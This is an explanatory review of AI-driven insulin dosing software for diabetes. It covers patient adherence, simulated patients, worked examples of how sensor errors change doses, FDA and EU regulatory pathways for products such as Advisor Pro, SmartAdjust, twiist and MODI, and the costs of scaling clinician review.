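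*Nurse-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Precision Management of Type 2 Diabetes* (Faruqui, Alaeddini and colleagues, 2024) was a smaller study that randomised 20 people with type 2 diabetes, half of whom received daily text messages about food and exercise. The messages were based on a digital twin, and nurses adjusted how heavily the software penalised poor predicted results. Steps recovered after the messages began and weight fell by an average of 5.9 pounds, which Faruqui and colleagues take as a sign that the system could improve adherence. But they tested the weight loss against the same group's starting weight, not against the control group. Participants also logged their own food, and such logs may become less complete when people eat more than advised.

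### How following part of the advice can cause harm

The dilution formula assumes that people who don't follow the advice gain nothing, but they can also end up worse off. Suppose someone with a glucose of 180 mg/dL receives advice to take 7 units of insulin for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. If each gram raises glucose by 4 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 40, the possible results include:

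| Insulin taken | Carbohydrate eaten | Final glucose |
|---|---|---|
| 7 units | 60 g | 180 + 240 − 280 = 140 mg/dL |
| 7 units | 40 g | 180 + 160 − 280 = 60 mg/dL |
| 5 units | 60 g | 180 + 240 − 200 = 220 mg/dL |
| 5 units | 40 g | 180 + 160 − 200 = 140 mg/dL |

The person who takes the full dose but leaves a third of the meal develops hypoglycaemia, although the software logs the advice as accepted. The person who expects to eat less and takes 5 units ends at a safe glucose level, but the software logs the advice as rejected.

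*Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* describes a test of a similar mismatch in people. Twelve adults with type 1 diabetes had breakfast once with the correct bolus and once with 130% of it. Nobody's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL after the correct bolus, but two people's did after the larger one, and three needed extra carbohydrate. The average lowest reading hardly changed (121 and 114 mg/dL), so comparing averages alone would have missed these lows. These participants used automated insulin delivery, which can reduce background insulin when glucose falls, a protection that people who inject their insulin don't have.

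Accepting only one of two linked changes can also cause harm. Suppose a person's basal insulin lowers their glucose by 80 mg/dL too much during the afternoon, but their lunchtime bolus is 2 units too small, and the two errors cancel out. Software recommends less basal insulin and 2 more units at lunch. If the person accepts only the larger lunchtime dose, their glucose will end the afternoon 80 mg/dL lower than before.

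Linked changes of this kind may be common. In the McGill trial, the algorithm had lowered basal insulin and raised mealtime settings for 10 of 42 people by the final week, and done the opposite for nine. Software could reduce the risk by asking people to accept or reject such changes as a set.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) mathematically models a person who sometimes follows an algorithm's advice and otherwise keeps to their usual policy. It shows that this mixture can improve or worsen results, so the best advice for someone who follows it only sometimes can differ from the best advice for someone who always does. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) describes a reinforcement learning program that learns how often a person follows its advice and takes this into account.

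Raising recommended insulin doses to allow for low adherence could be dangerous. If someone needs 8 units but usually takes only 80% of the recommended dose, software could recommend 10 to get them to take 8. On any day they follow the advice exactly, they will take 2 units too many. It would be safer to find out why they reduce their doses.

### How often people accept a dose

In the McGill trial, participants overrode 41 of the algorithm's 504 weekly recommendations, or about 8%. Among algorithm users, those who used the app more did not have better HbA1c results. Kobayati and colleagues think app use mostly reflected how many meals people ate, which would make it a poor measure of adherence.

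*Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* (Pinsker, Church and colleagues, 2022) followed 25 people using the Omnipod 5 insulin pump's calculator. In the first week the calculator used finger-prick readings, and in the second it used sensor readings and adjusted the dose for whether glucose was rising or falling. People took a median of 89% of their boluses exactly as recommended in the first week and 91% in the second. So people don't always follow an adaptive calculator's recommendations less often than an ordinary one's, although these participants already knew the pump and used each version for only a week.

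Rodrigues and colleagues note that health professionals followed advice closely in the iNCDSS trial, and nurses did the same in a study of home care. *Effects of a Digital Decision Support System on Diabetes Management* (Lichtenegger, Scholle-Winkler and colleagues, 2026) studied GlucoTab, a rule-based system that home care nurses in Austria used for nine older adults with type 2 diabetes. The software recorded each recommendation and what the nurse did, and the nurses followed more than 94% of its advice.

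| System | Who decided | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| ABC4D | Patients | 78.7% of meal doses (median) |
| Ordinary calculator in the ABC4D trial | Patients | 93.5% of meal doses (median) |
| Omnipod 5 calculator with sensor | Patients | 91% of boluses (median) |
| McGill algorithm | Patients | 92% of weekly recommendations |
| GlucoTab | Nurses | Above 94% |
| iNCDSS | Physicians | 98.9% |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. For example, leaving a weekly change in place takes less effort than confirming a dose at every meal.

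Physicians used GlucoTab differently from the nurses, choosing their own starting dose for eight of the nine patients. This is weak evidence of distrust, because GlucoTab offered to calculate a starting dose only for people new to insulin, and all nine patients were already taking insulin. After the three-month study, general practitioners made the suggested changes to basal insulin for five of the eight surviving patients. Even when nurses follow a plan closely, the next person responsible for the patient's care may not.

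An acceptance rate also doesn't show whether people take too much or too little. *A novel method for measuring patients' adherence to insulin dosing guidelines* (Toussi, Choleau and colleagues, 2008) compared 1,656 dose changes made by 28 teenagers at a diabetes camp with the changes that written rules required. The two agreed in 45% of cases. The teenagers chose a higher dose than the rules in 30% of cases and a lower one in 26%, and in 2% they changed the dose in the opposite direction. Agreement was much higher for the bedtime basal dose (70%) than for the breakfast bolus (38%). Meals were fixed and physicians supervised the camp, so following the rules at home is probably harder.

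### Trust, burden and justified overrides

People may trust a system more if its changes are small and they can refuse them. Kobayati and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had used the McGill algorithm. Ten expressed strong trust in it, and six liked its gradual changes. One valued the "option to override". But these were volunteers who had completed a trial, so people who distrust such systems were probably underrepresented.

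Extra work can make people stop using a system even if they trust it. Montanari and colleagues suspect that HbA1c fell less with GLIC because the app required several steps to calculate a dose. They classed 63% of the remaining GLIC users as adherent, compared with 75% for COMBO, but that difference could be due to chance. To count as adherent, people had to test their glucose at least three times a day, which doesn't show whether they took the recommended dose.

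Patients may also use a tool less once a study's support ends. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Different Dietary Educational Approaches for Carbohydrate Counting*, 60% of participants given a bolus calculator used it several times a day during the study. By the later follow-up, 36% had stopped using it. At six months, when most people were still using the calculator, HbA1c was no better than with standard care, so the later drop in use can't explain that result.

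Reducing the work patients have to do may improve adherence. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that the voice assistant that adjusted basal insulin in type 2 diabetes led to better adherence and less distress than usual care. Patients only had to report a fasting reading and take one dose a day, so the same approach might not work as well for doses at every meal.

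The aim should not be to have people accept every recommendation. If five of 100 recommended doses are dangerous, someone with a 95% acceptance rate may have rejected all five, or may have accepted them and rejected five good ones. Researchers therefore need to record why people override a dose and have clinicians review those cases, along with a sample of accepted doses.

A useful explanation would help people tell good advice from bad. If an app shows that it raised tomorrow's lunchtime dose because glucose was high after lunch today, someone who forgot today's insulin can see that the change is wrong. An explanation that only makes people more confident could make them more likely to accept dangerous doses as well as good ones. The ABC4D and McGill trials did not compare advice with and without explanations, so they can't show how much explanations would help.

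People who experiment with an app can also appear in its logs to be refusing its advice. Kobayati and colleagues interviewed 24 people, and seven of them, from both groups, said they had used the app to learn. One entered 15 or 20 grams of carbohydrate to see how much they could eat before the app recommended a unit of insulin. If the software counts every calculation as advice, this person will seem to have ignored much of it.

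### Simulated patients who make mistakes

Researchers have started to add patient behaviour to simulators. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes a model that combines the UVA/Padova simulator with rules for how often a person checks their glucose and when and how they treat it. Two virtual patients with the same physiology can then have different results because they make different decisions.

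Roversi, Vettoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, made the meal errors in this model more realistic. They used data from 50 adults who had estimated the carbohydrate in 692 meals, and compared each estimate with a dietitian's. People underestimated about 63% of the meals, and errors grew with meal size. The average error followed the line

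estimated carbohydrate − actual carbohydrate = 10.54 − 0.28 × actual carbohydrate

For a 100-gram meal, the average estimate is therefore about 17.5 grams too low. With a carbohydrate ratio of 10 grams per unit, the dose is 1.75 units too small. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, this leaves glucose 70 mg/dL too high.

The previous version of the model drew percentage errors at random, regardless of the meal. The new version reproduces the tendency to underestimate large meals, but its equation explains only 35% of the variation in errors, so the simulation adds the rest as random noise. Rare large errors matter most for safety. One person overestimated a meal of 40 to 60 grams by 70 grams, enough for 7 extra units of insulin. A simulation that limits errors to 20%, as Lee and colleagues' dosing experiment did, would exclude this mistake.

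Missed doses matter especially for software that learns from each day's results. ABBA adjusts a meal dose partly according to glucose after the same meal the day before. If someone forgets their insulin at Monday's lunch but the software treats the dose as taken, it may raise Tuesday's lunch dose because of the high reading. If they take that dose, their glucose could fall too low. This problem can't appear in a simulation where everyone takes every dose.

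Khamesian and colleagues tested GUIDE, the program that recommends a snack, a bolus or no action each hour, with main meals that varied in time and size and were generated independently of its advice. The simulator applied the recommended action, so the test included irregular eating but not people ignoring the advice.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator that models whether patients accept recommended boluses and meals. The acceptance model includes safety checks, so virtual patients may refuse some dangerous advice that a tired or trusting person would accept. The main experiments tested how programs performed on new virtual patients and did not measure the effect of adherence separately. The team also tested a safety layer that gives 15 grams of carbohydrate when glucose falls below 60 mg/dL,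 whereas an app can only recommend that a real person eat it.

*DiabAgent* (2026) instead specifies difficult events in advance. Its benchmark has 32 scenario designs, and each task lasts 72 hours by default. In one, a person takes insulin for a meal, cancels the meal and then exercises. In another, exercise and missed meals cause low blood glucose while the glucose sensor reads too high. The benchmark can also vary whether the program receives meal times and carbohydrate amounts, or written reports of the person's plans, so testers can check whether the program performs better when the person tells it they have skipped lunch.

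Scenarios like these can expose a dangerous response, but they can't predict how often people will skip meals or ignore advice. Developers could use acceptance data from feasibility trials to set those rates, then repeat the simulation assuming lower acceptance. They should also let lapses occur together, since someone who is ill may eat less, miss a dose and stop answering the app on the same day.

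## What regulators require before clinical use

A company can sell dosing software in the United States without running a randomised trial. The FDA must accept that the product is reasonably safe and effective for a stated use, which it usually decides by comparing the product with one already on the market. Some software for clinicians needs no FDA review.

Permission to test a system is separate from permission to sell it. Health Canada's authorisation of the McGill trial, for example, let the researchers try their algorithm on people. It did not let them market the app, and it did not mean that Health Canada had judged that the algorithm worked.

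### When dosing software counts as a medical device

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Two law firms describe the test in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

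1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from a sensor system.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

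Software that advises patients fails the third condition. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force in December 2026, device rules still apply to software intended for patients or caregivers that meets the definition of a device. An app like ABC4D would therefore need FDA review.

Software that advises clinicians may be exempt. A program that shows a doctor a patient's fasting glucose readings next to the standard rule of adding 2 units of basal insulin every 3 days would probably qualify, because the doctor can check the arithmetic in seconds. RL-DITR, the hospital system from Shanghai, probably would not, because a doctor can't retrace how its neural network calculated a dose. A program that analyses CGM data is likely to fail the first condition, because a series of sensor readings counts as a pattern.

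The 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that, according to Covington, critics accused of adding conditions that were not in the law. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a clinician one recommendation instead of several options did not qualify as non-device software. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This may not help dosing software much, because slightly different doses, such as 6 and 7 units of insulin, are often both reasonable.

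### De Novo and 510(k)

US law divides devices into classes I, II and III, with the strictest controls in class III. The FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) explains that a new kind of device starts in class III automatically, whatever its risk. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the company must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

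A company with a new but less risky device can instead submit a De Novo request. If the FDA agrees, it places the device in class I or II. For class II, it also writes special controls, which are binding requirements for that device and all later devices of the same type.

Later products can use the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, it must not raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions, and the company must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA "clears" devices through this route and uses "approval" for the class III process.

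Showing substantial equivalence means comparing a device with its predicate, whereas proving benefit means comparing patients who use the device with similar patients who don't. Equivalence is good indirect evidence of the new device's benefit if the predicate's benefit is proven, but not if it is unknown.

Small differences can also build up over a chain of predicates. Suppose the first product keeps people's glucose in range 70% of the time, and each new one may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the one before. The fifth successor could keep glucose in range only 60% of the time, even though every comparison was acceptable. The FDA sets no such fixed margin and can ask for clinical data, but the example shows why a clearance can't replace a trial against usual care.

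### The special controls for dosing software

Two sets of FDA special controls matter most for AI treatment recommendations in diabetes. One applies to insulin therapy adjustment devices, the FDA's term for software that recommends changes to insulin treatment. The other, in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), applies to software that calculates doses and sends commands to a pump.

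| | Recommends changes (21 CFR 862.1358) | Controls a pump (21 CFR 862.1356) |
|---|---|---|
| First product | Advisor Pro, 2018 | Control-IQ, 2019 |
| Clinical evidence | "Robust data" that the recommendations are clinically valid | Clinical data from the intended population in realistic use, covering every approved use |
| Human-factors testing | Data showing that users understand the recommendations | A study showing that intended users can operate it safely |
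| Limits on use | Not for automated dosing | Normally only with sensors and pumps cleared for this purpose; not for children without supporting evidence |
| Training plan | Not specified | Required for users and clinicians |
| Data collection after clearance | Not specified | Required if the FDA considers it necessary |

Neither regulation requires a randomised trial, a control group or a minimum number of participants. The pump regulation repeatedly uses the phrase "as determined by FDA", which leaves much of the standard to the reviewers. Its requirement for clinical data is still stricter than the one for advice software, where "robust data" need not come from patients who followed the advice.

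Human-factors testing checks whether people can use a product correctly, which a glucose trial may not reveal. For example, raising someone's carbohydrate ratio from 10 to 12 grams per unit lowers the dose for a 60-gram meal from 6 units to 5. Someone who thinks a higher ratio means more insulin might inject 7 units instead. With a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, the 2 extra units would leave their glucose 80 mg/dL lower than intended, even though the recommendation was correct.

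Both regulations also cover the devices and data the software depends on. Makers of advice software must state how much data the program needs, how accurate the glucose sensor must be and which insulins are compatible. The labelling must also warn about problems such as time zone changes. If someone flies from New York to London without resetting their pump, it records an 8 am breakfast as a 3 am meal, and the software could change the wrong setting.

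The maker of an automated system must show that treatment stays safe when its devices lose contact with each other. SmartAdjust, the software in the Omnipod 5 pump, switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the pump then delivers no more than the basal insulin already programmed.

### What simulated evidence can support

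The FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models in device submissions applies to models based on physical or physiological mechanisms, such as the UVA/Padova simulator. It excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so it does not cover a learned emulator like GlyTwin's.

Under this guidance, a company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk of relying on the model, which depends on two things:

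- **Model influence:** how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence.
- **Decision consequence:** how serious the harm could be if the decision is wrong.

Suppose a company wants to know whether an insulin controller is safe when a glucose sensor stops working overnight. A simulation of the failure has limited influence on the decision if the company also tests the equipment and studies people using it, but high influence if it replaces the human study. An insulin overdose can be fatal, so the consequence of a wrong decision is serious either way, but replacing the human study requires much stronger evidence that the model is right.

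Evidence for a simulator can include checks of its computer code, comparisons with measurements from people, and estimates of the uncertainty in its results. The comparisons have to suit the question the simulator is used to answer. In the study by Gingras and colleagues, the simulation matched real patients better on low glucose than on mean glucose. Even in a larger study, such a result might support using the simulator to look for dangerously low glucose, but not to claim a particular mean glucose.

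The FDA accepted the simulator in 2008 for preclinical testing, not as proof of benefit. Simulation alone is not enough for software that controls a pump, because the special controls require clinical data.

### Advisor Pro and the evidence for a new type of device

DreaMed Diabetes submitted a De Novo request for Advisor Pro in August 2017, and the FDA granted it in June 2018. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by the software firm Innolitics, describes two small clinical studies.

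In the first study, nine diabetes specialists in Germany, Israel and Slovenia each reviewed three weeks of data from 15 children and adolescents who used insulin pumps. Advisor Pro's recommendations were generally similar to the specialists' for basal insulin and the carbohydrate ratio, but differed for the correction factor. The specialists also disagreed with each other. Like RL-DITR's review of past cases, the study did not show whether patients would do better.

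The second study randomised 13 patients at a children's hospital in Israel, six to treatment guided by Advisor Pro and seven to treatment guided by a physician. The Advisor Pro group had more time in range and less time below range, and neither group had a serious adverse event. Having no events in six patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%, by the calculation used earlier for feasibility trials.

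The FDA concluded that the two studies supported safety but were "not sufficient to demonstrate increased effectiveness" on recognised clinical outcomes. It still decided that the likely benefits outweighed the risks. Those benefits were mainly convenience and the chance to adjust pump settings more often, because the software could save clinicians time. The evidence did not include the randomised trial that later found Advisor Pro noninferior to specialist physicians.

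The decision depended heavily on health professionals, who had to review every recommendation and could change or reject it before the patient saw it. The original clearance also excluded people under 6, those over 65, pregnant women, and anyone who used automated insulin delivery, injected insulin or took other glucose-lowering drugs. Advisor Pro's only record of medication was the insulin delivered by the pump, so it could have wrongly attributed the effect of an injection or another drug to incorrect pump settings.

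DreaMed also ran a human-factors study to test whether 48 patients and caregivers and 15 health professionals could use the product. Participants received training, took a break of at least an hour so they would forget some of it, and then completed simulated tasks that did not change anyone's treatment.

A further clearance in 2019 was again based on comparisons with experts. Innolitics reports that 17 specialists and the software made recommendations from the records of 15 patients. Once Advisor Pro was on the market, other companies could use it as a predicate, although the FDA had said that Advisor Pro's original studies did not show better glucose control.

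### SmartAdjust for type 2 diabetes

The FDA had already cleared SmartAdjust for type 1 diabetes when its maker, Insulet, asked to extend it to adults with type 2. The predicate was the type 1 version of the same software, but the special controls still required clinical data for the new population.

Insulet enrolled 343 adults in a study at 21 US sites. Of these, 305 began treatment and 289 completed it. Participants followed their usual treatment for 14 days, then used the automated system for 13 weeks. The study had no control group.

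Mean HbA1c fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 8.2% to 7.4% (95% confidence interval for the change −1.0 to −0.7). The formal test required only that HbA1c be no more than 0.3 points higher at the end than at the start. With an interval this narrow, the system could have passed even if mean HbA1c had risen by 0.1 points.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in HbA1c the algorithm caused. About 94% of those treated had previously injected their insulin, and a quarter had never used a CGM. They received a pump, a sensor, training and the attention that comes with a study, all at once. Some might also have improved without any new device. HbA1c fell from 10.1% to 8.1% in those who started at 9% or above, but a group chosen for high readings will usually have somewhat lower ones later.

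Beyond ordinary days, the study had participants eat meals with at least 60 grams of carbohydrate, twice with a bolus and twice without, and exercise on three days without changing their glucose target. Such tests can show how the system performs when people forget insulin or are active, two situations that many simulations leave out.

One participant had severe hypoglycaemia after requesting a manual bolus too large for the food they ate. The algorithm stopped insulin as glucose fell, but it could not remove the insulin already injected. The FDA's announcement said that no serious adverse events were related to SmartAdjust, which is consistent with attributing the hypoglycaemia to the manual bolus. For patients, however, manual boluses are part of using the system.

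The FDA's summary warns against using SmartAdjust in pregnancy, critical illness or dialysis, because nobody had evaluated its safety in those groups. It also warns against use by people who need less than 5 units of insulin a day. In August 2024, 67 days after receiving the submission, the FDA (2024) found the new version substantially equivalent to its predicate.

### twiist for type 2 diabetes

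By October 2026, three automated systems had clearance for type 2 diabetes, according to Bellini (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*. The FDA cleared a fourth that month, twiist from Sequel Med Tech. Bellini reports that twiist's main trial included 307 adults and lasted 13 weeks. HbA1c fell by 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 0.9), and time in range rose from 57% to 73%. No participant had severe hypoglycaemia.

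This trial also had no control group, according to its official title in ClinicalTrialsFind's *Innovative Automated Insulin Delivery System for Type 2 Diabetes*. But other explanations are unlikely to account for all of the 16-point increase. In the University of Virginia's trial of dosing advice, time in range rose by about 5 points in the comparison group. If the twiist participants would also have gained 5 points without the system, its effect would still be about 11 points.

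None of the 307 people had a severe low, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% over 13 weeks. The same result in a small pilot would be less informative because it would be compatible with higher rates. Bellini suggests that clearance for type 2 diabetes may also make insurers more willing to pay for the system and help clinicians with little pump experience prescribe it.

### MODI and advice sent straight to patients

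MODI, also from DreaMed, is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject basal insulin, with or without mealtime insulin. It uses CGM readings and logged doses to recommend changes. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a clinician does not have to configure the initial dosing settings or approve each change.

That removes the safeguard the FDA relied on most for Advisor Pro. If MODI recommends too much insulin, the remaining protections are its software limits and the patient's judgement. More frequent dose changes could help people whose doses would otherwise stay the same between appointments, but a wrong change could affect many injections before a clinician notices.

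The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* calls MODI the first FDA-cleared technology to bring continuous algorithmic dose adjustment to people who inject, covering both basal-only and mealtime regimens, but two earlier products were cleared to do parts of this. Dexcom Smart Basal, which uses CGM data to adjust one type of basal insulin in type 2 diabetes, was cleared before MODI, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). Welldoc's BlueStar app had clearance to adjust basal insulin by June 2020 and mealtime insulin by September 2021, according to The Hospitalist. MODI's novelty is therefore its combination of CGM data, coverage of both regimens and independence from clinicians.

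The Jerusalem Post article does not describe the clinical evidence behind the clearance. DreaMed has publicised two human studies of MODI, which are easy to confuse.

| | Slovenian study | MODIUS |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One hospital, in Ljubljana | Three listed |
| Participants | Not stated in the company's release | 102 planned |
| Control group | None mentioned | None |
| Status | Main results announced in March 2026 | Enrolling in June 2026 |
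| Result | HbA1c down 0.38 points | None in the registry entry |

DreaMed Diabetes reported the Slovenian results in a press release, *DreaMed’s MODI Dose Guidance Solution (DGS) Demonstrates Glycemic Safety and Improved Control* (2026). The company said that the study met its main safety goal and that no serious adverse events were related to MODI. Without the number of participants, readers can't calculate how high the rate of severe harm could still be.

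The release also highlights larger gains in people who started with poor control. HbA1c fell by 0.88 points in those who started above 8%, and time in range rose by 7.5 points in those who started below 70%. Some of these people would probably have improved anyway, and only a control group could show how much of the overall fall in HbA1c was due to the app.

The MODIUS trial will follow adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes for 13 weeks after two weeks of their usual treatment, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes*. Someone who enrolled on 1 June 2026 would have finished in mid-September, about two weeks before The Jerusalem Post reported the clearance. The completed trial is therefore very unlikely to have been the basis for the clearance.

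MODIUS also excludes people who have had more than one episode of severe hypoglycaemia in the past six months, who take steroid tablets or injections, or who the investigators doubt can follow the study procedures. Even a good result would provide little evidence of how safe MODI is for them. The clearance covers only type 2 diabetes, although the Slovenian release described MODI as a product for type 1 as well. People with type 1 generally have a higher risk of severe hypoglycaemia, so a good safety record in type 2 would not show that MODI is safe for them.

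### How the European Union differs

The EU has no direct equivalent of the 510(k). Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Since an insulin overdose can kill, a manufacturer of dosing-advice software would have to justify a class below III by showing how the design limits that danger, while closed-loop systems are class III.

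For all these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence. That evidence must include a clinical evaluation, which reviews data on the device's safety, performance and benefits for its intended use. The data may come from the manufacturer's own studies, published research or an equivalent device. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation.

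The EU and the United States both allow evidence from similar products, but the EU requires the manufacturer to use it to support a wider assessment of benefit and risk. The investigation of a class III device could still be a single-group study, like those for SmartAdjust and twiist, rather than a randomised trial.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI medical devices as high-risk if they need assessment by a notified body. It adds duties for these devices, including managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping logs and designing the system so that people can oversee it. For an insulin program, checking the data could mean asking whether it includes enough older people or people with kidney disease. A developer would struggle to show human oversight if its app gave patients a dose but no way to question or refuse it.

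These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Neither proposal would remove the need for a clinical evaluation under the Medical Device Regulation.

### Whether the bar is too low or too slow

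People who want faster clearance can point to the harm slow care already does. For example, the clinics in the voice assistant trial changed basal insulin less than once a month. If a reasonably safe app could adjust it more often, requiring a large trial first would leave many people with high glucose for years.

Regulatory review can add to the delay. The FDA is supposed to decide De Novo requests within 120 days, but Advisor Pro's took 299, though that may include time spent waiting for the company's answers. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that when the FDA revised its decision support guidance in January 2026, its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They note that the agency did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

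The next day, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. The special controls for dosing software remain binding because they are regulations rather than guidance.

The argument for stricter requirements is that plausible systems often fail to improve care. If regulators had cleared ABC4D on its early results alone, it could have gone on sale before its randomised trial found no clear benefit. Patients and insurers might then have paid for a system no better than the one they had.

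The right amount of evidence depends partly on the likely size of the effect. A single-group study can be informative for automated delivery, where time in range may rise by 16 percentage points. It is much less useful for dosing advice, because HbA1c may change by only a few tenths of a percentage point and participants often improve without the software. Advice that goes directly to patients also lacks a clinician's check, which strengthens the case for a randomised trial before wide use.

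Two US programmes are designed to let companies gather evidence while patients use their products. The FDA announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) in December 2025. The agency can choose certain digital health devices and decline to enforce some requirements, including premarket authorisation, while their makers collect and report data. The devices are for patients in ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model due to start in July 2026 that links payment to results in chronic conditions, including diabetes.

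This approach could reveal problems that a 13-week study would miss, such as people losing interest after six months. But if companies only compare patients' HbA1c before and after, the results will have the same weakness as a single-group trial. Payment for improvement could make this worse, because a provider could earn more by enrolling people whose glucose was temporarily high.

Randomising the order in which clinics start would largely solve the problem. If 40 clinics wanted a dosing app, 20 chosen by lot could begin in January and the rest in July. In June, researchers could assess whether the app helped by comparing HbA1c across all eligible patients at the two sets of clinics, including patients who never opened it. Every clinic would have the app within six months.

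## Scaling up and maintaining a deployed system

A cleared dosing system has to keep working for thousands of people whose sensors fail, whose phones update overnight and whose treatment changes. In a trial, staff follow up on missing data and check unusual cases. In routine use, someone has to pay for that work, and much of it grows with the number of users.

### The path from sensor to recommendation

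The McGill system, which lowered HbA1c in its trial, depended on a long chain of devices and services. Kobayati and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The person scans a glucose sensor, and the readings go to the sensor maker's online platform.
2. Before injecting, they type the glucose value, trend arrow and any carbohydrate count into a separate dosing app, then confirm or change the dose it calculates.
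3. The app sends these entries to a second online service whenever the phone has a connection.
4. Once a week, an algorithm on a cloud computer combines both sets of data and calculates new settings.
5. The app shows the new settings, which take effect once the person acknowledges them.

Most of these steps can go wrong without an error message. If someone injects 6 units at lunch and forgets to log them, the algorithm receives a fall in glucose with no recorded cause and may recommend less insulin. The trial's app sent an alert after three missed basal entries in a row, or if someone made three or fewer entries in 36 hours, so one forgotten lunch entry would not trigger it. A pen that records doses automatically would log the lunch dose.

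Pump logs avoid forgotten entries but have other gaps. Arefeen and colleagues collected data from 100 people for GlyTwin but could use only 50, because of long stretches of missing sensor data, no carbohydrate entries from people who mostly used the pump's quick bolus, and pump reports in inconsistent formats. The reports were PDFs, so the team cropped the relevant areas and used character recognition to read the basal rates and pump modes. A filter removed extreme values, but it would not catch a basal rate of 0.8 units an hour misread as 0.3, because both are plausible.

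Arefeen and colleagues found that people with high glucose often reported carbohydrates they weren't eating to get extra insulin from the pump. When several carbohydrate entries came close together, the team kept only the largest, which would also remove a real second helping.

If a clinic had the same problems, half of its patients might get no advice, and people who don't count carbohydrate would be more likely to go without it. GlyTwin's data also came from a single pairing of devices, the Tandem t:slim X2 pump with the Dexcom G6 Pro sensor. Other pumps adjust insulin by different rules and store their data differently, so each new pairing needs its own software connection and tests.

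Running the algorithm inside the pump would remove some of the connections the system depends on. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a neural network for automated delivery that needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for its predecessor. A program that small could run without a phone or an internet connection, although it would still need the sensor.

### How a sensor error changes a dose

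Two sensors on the same person can disagree about low glucose, as the FreeStyle Libre and the Dexcom did in the McGill trial over an average of 47 days of shared data. Kobayati and colleagues suspect the Libre overstated lows, but only blood tests could show which sensor was right.

To see the effect on a dose, suppose someone has a true glucose of 200 mg/dL, a target of 120 mg/dL, a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit and no active insulin. They are not eating, so the whole dose is a correction.

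| Sensor error | Reading | Correction dose | Final true glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg/dL too low | 170 mg/dL | 1.25 units | 150 mg/dL |
| None | 200 mg/dL | 2 units | 120 mg/dL |
| 30 mg/dL too high | 230 mg/dL | 2.75 units | 90 mg/dL |
| 60 mg/dL too high | 260 mg/dL | 3.5 units | 60 mg/dL |

The sensor's error changes the dose by that error divided by the correction factor, so the final glucose is off by the full sensor error. If the error stays the same, the sensor in the last row will read 120, the target, when the person's glucose is actually 60, so no alarm will sound.

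Rounding can make this better or worse. Most people using the McGill algorithm (32 of 42) had mealtime pens that deliver only whole units. A dose of 2.75 units would become 3, leaving this person at 80 mg/dL instead of 90.

Sensor errors also affect software that learns from the readings. The McGill algorithm has a safety rule that makes its recommendations less aggressive when glucose after meals runs low. A sensor that reads too low could trigger the rule week after week, and the person's true glucose would drift up while the readings looked fine.

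### Clinician review as a limit on scale

Computing power is unlikely to limit the number of users. GlyTwin takes about 5.2 seconds to produce a recommendation, so one recommendation per meal for 10,000 people eating three meals a day would take 43 hours of computing per day, which two machines running around the clock could handle.

Human review is more expensive. In the McGill trial, changes large enough to need a clinician's approval (more than 30%) arose 50 times among 42 people in 12 weeks:

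50 ÷ (42 × 12) = 0.099 reviews per person per week

For 10,000 users, that is about 990 reviews a week. At 10 minutes each, they would take 165 hours, enough work for four or five full-time clinicians. At $100 an hour, the reviews would cost about $86 per user per year.

The estimate assumes that the new users resemble the trial's participants, who all had an HbA1c of at least 7.5%, and that everyone is in their first 12 weeks. The review workload would probably fall as people's settings stabilised, then rise again whenever many new users joined. The 10 minutes and the $100 are guesses, and a reviewer who had to telephone the patient would need longer.

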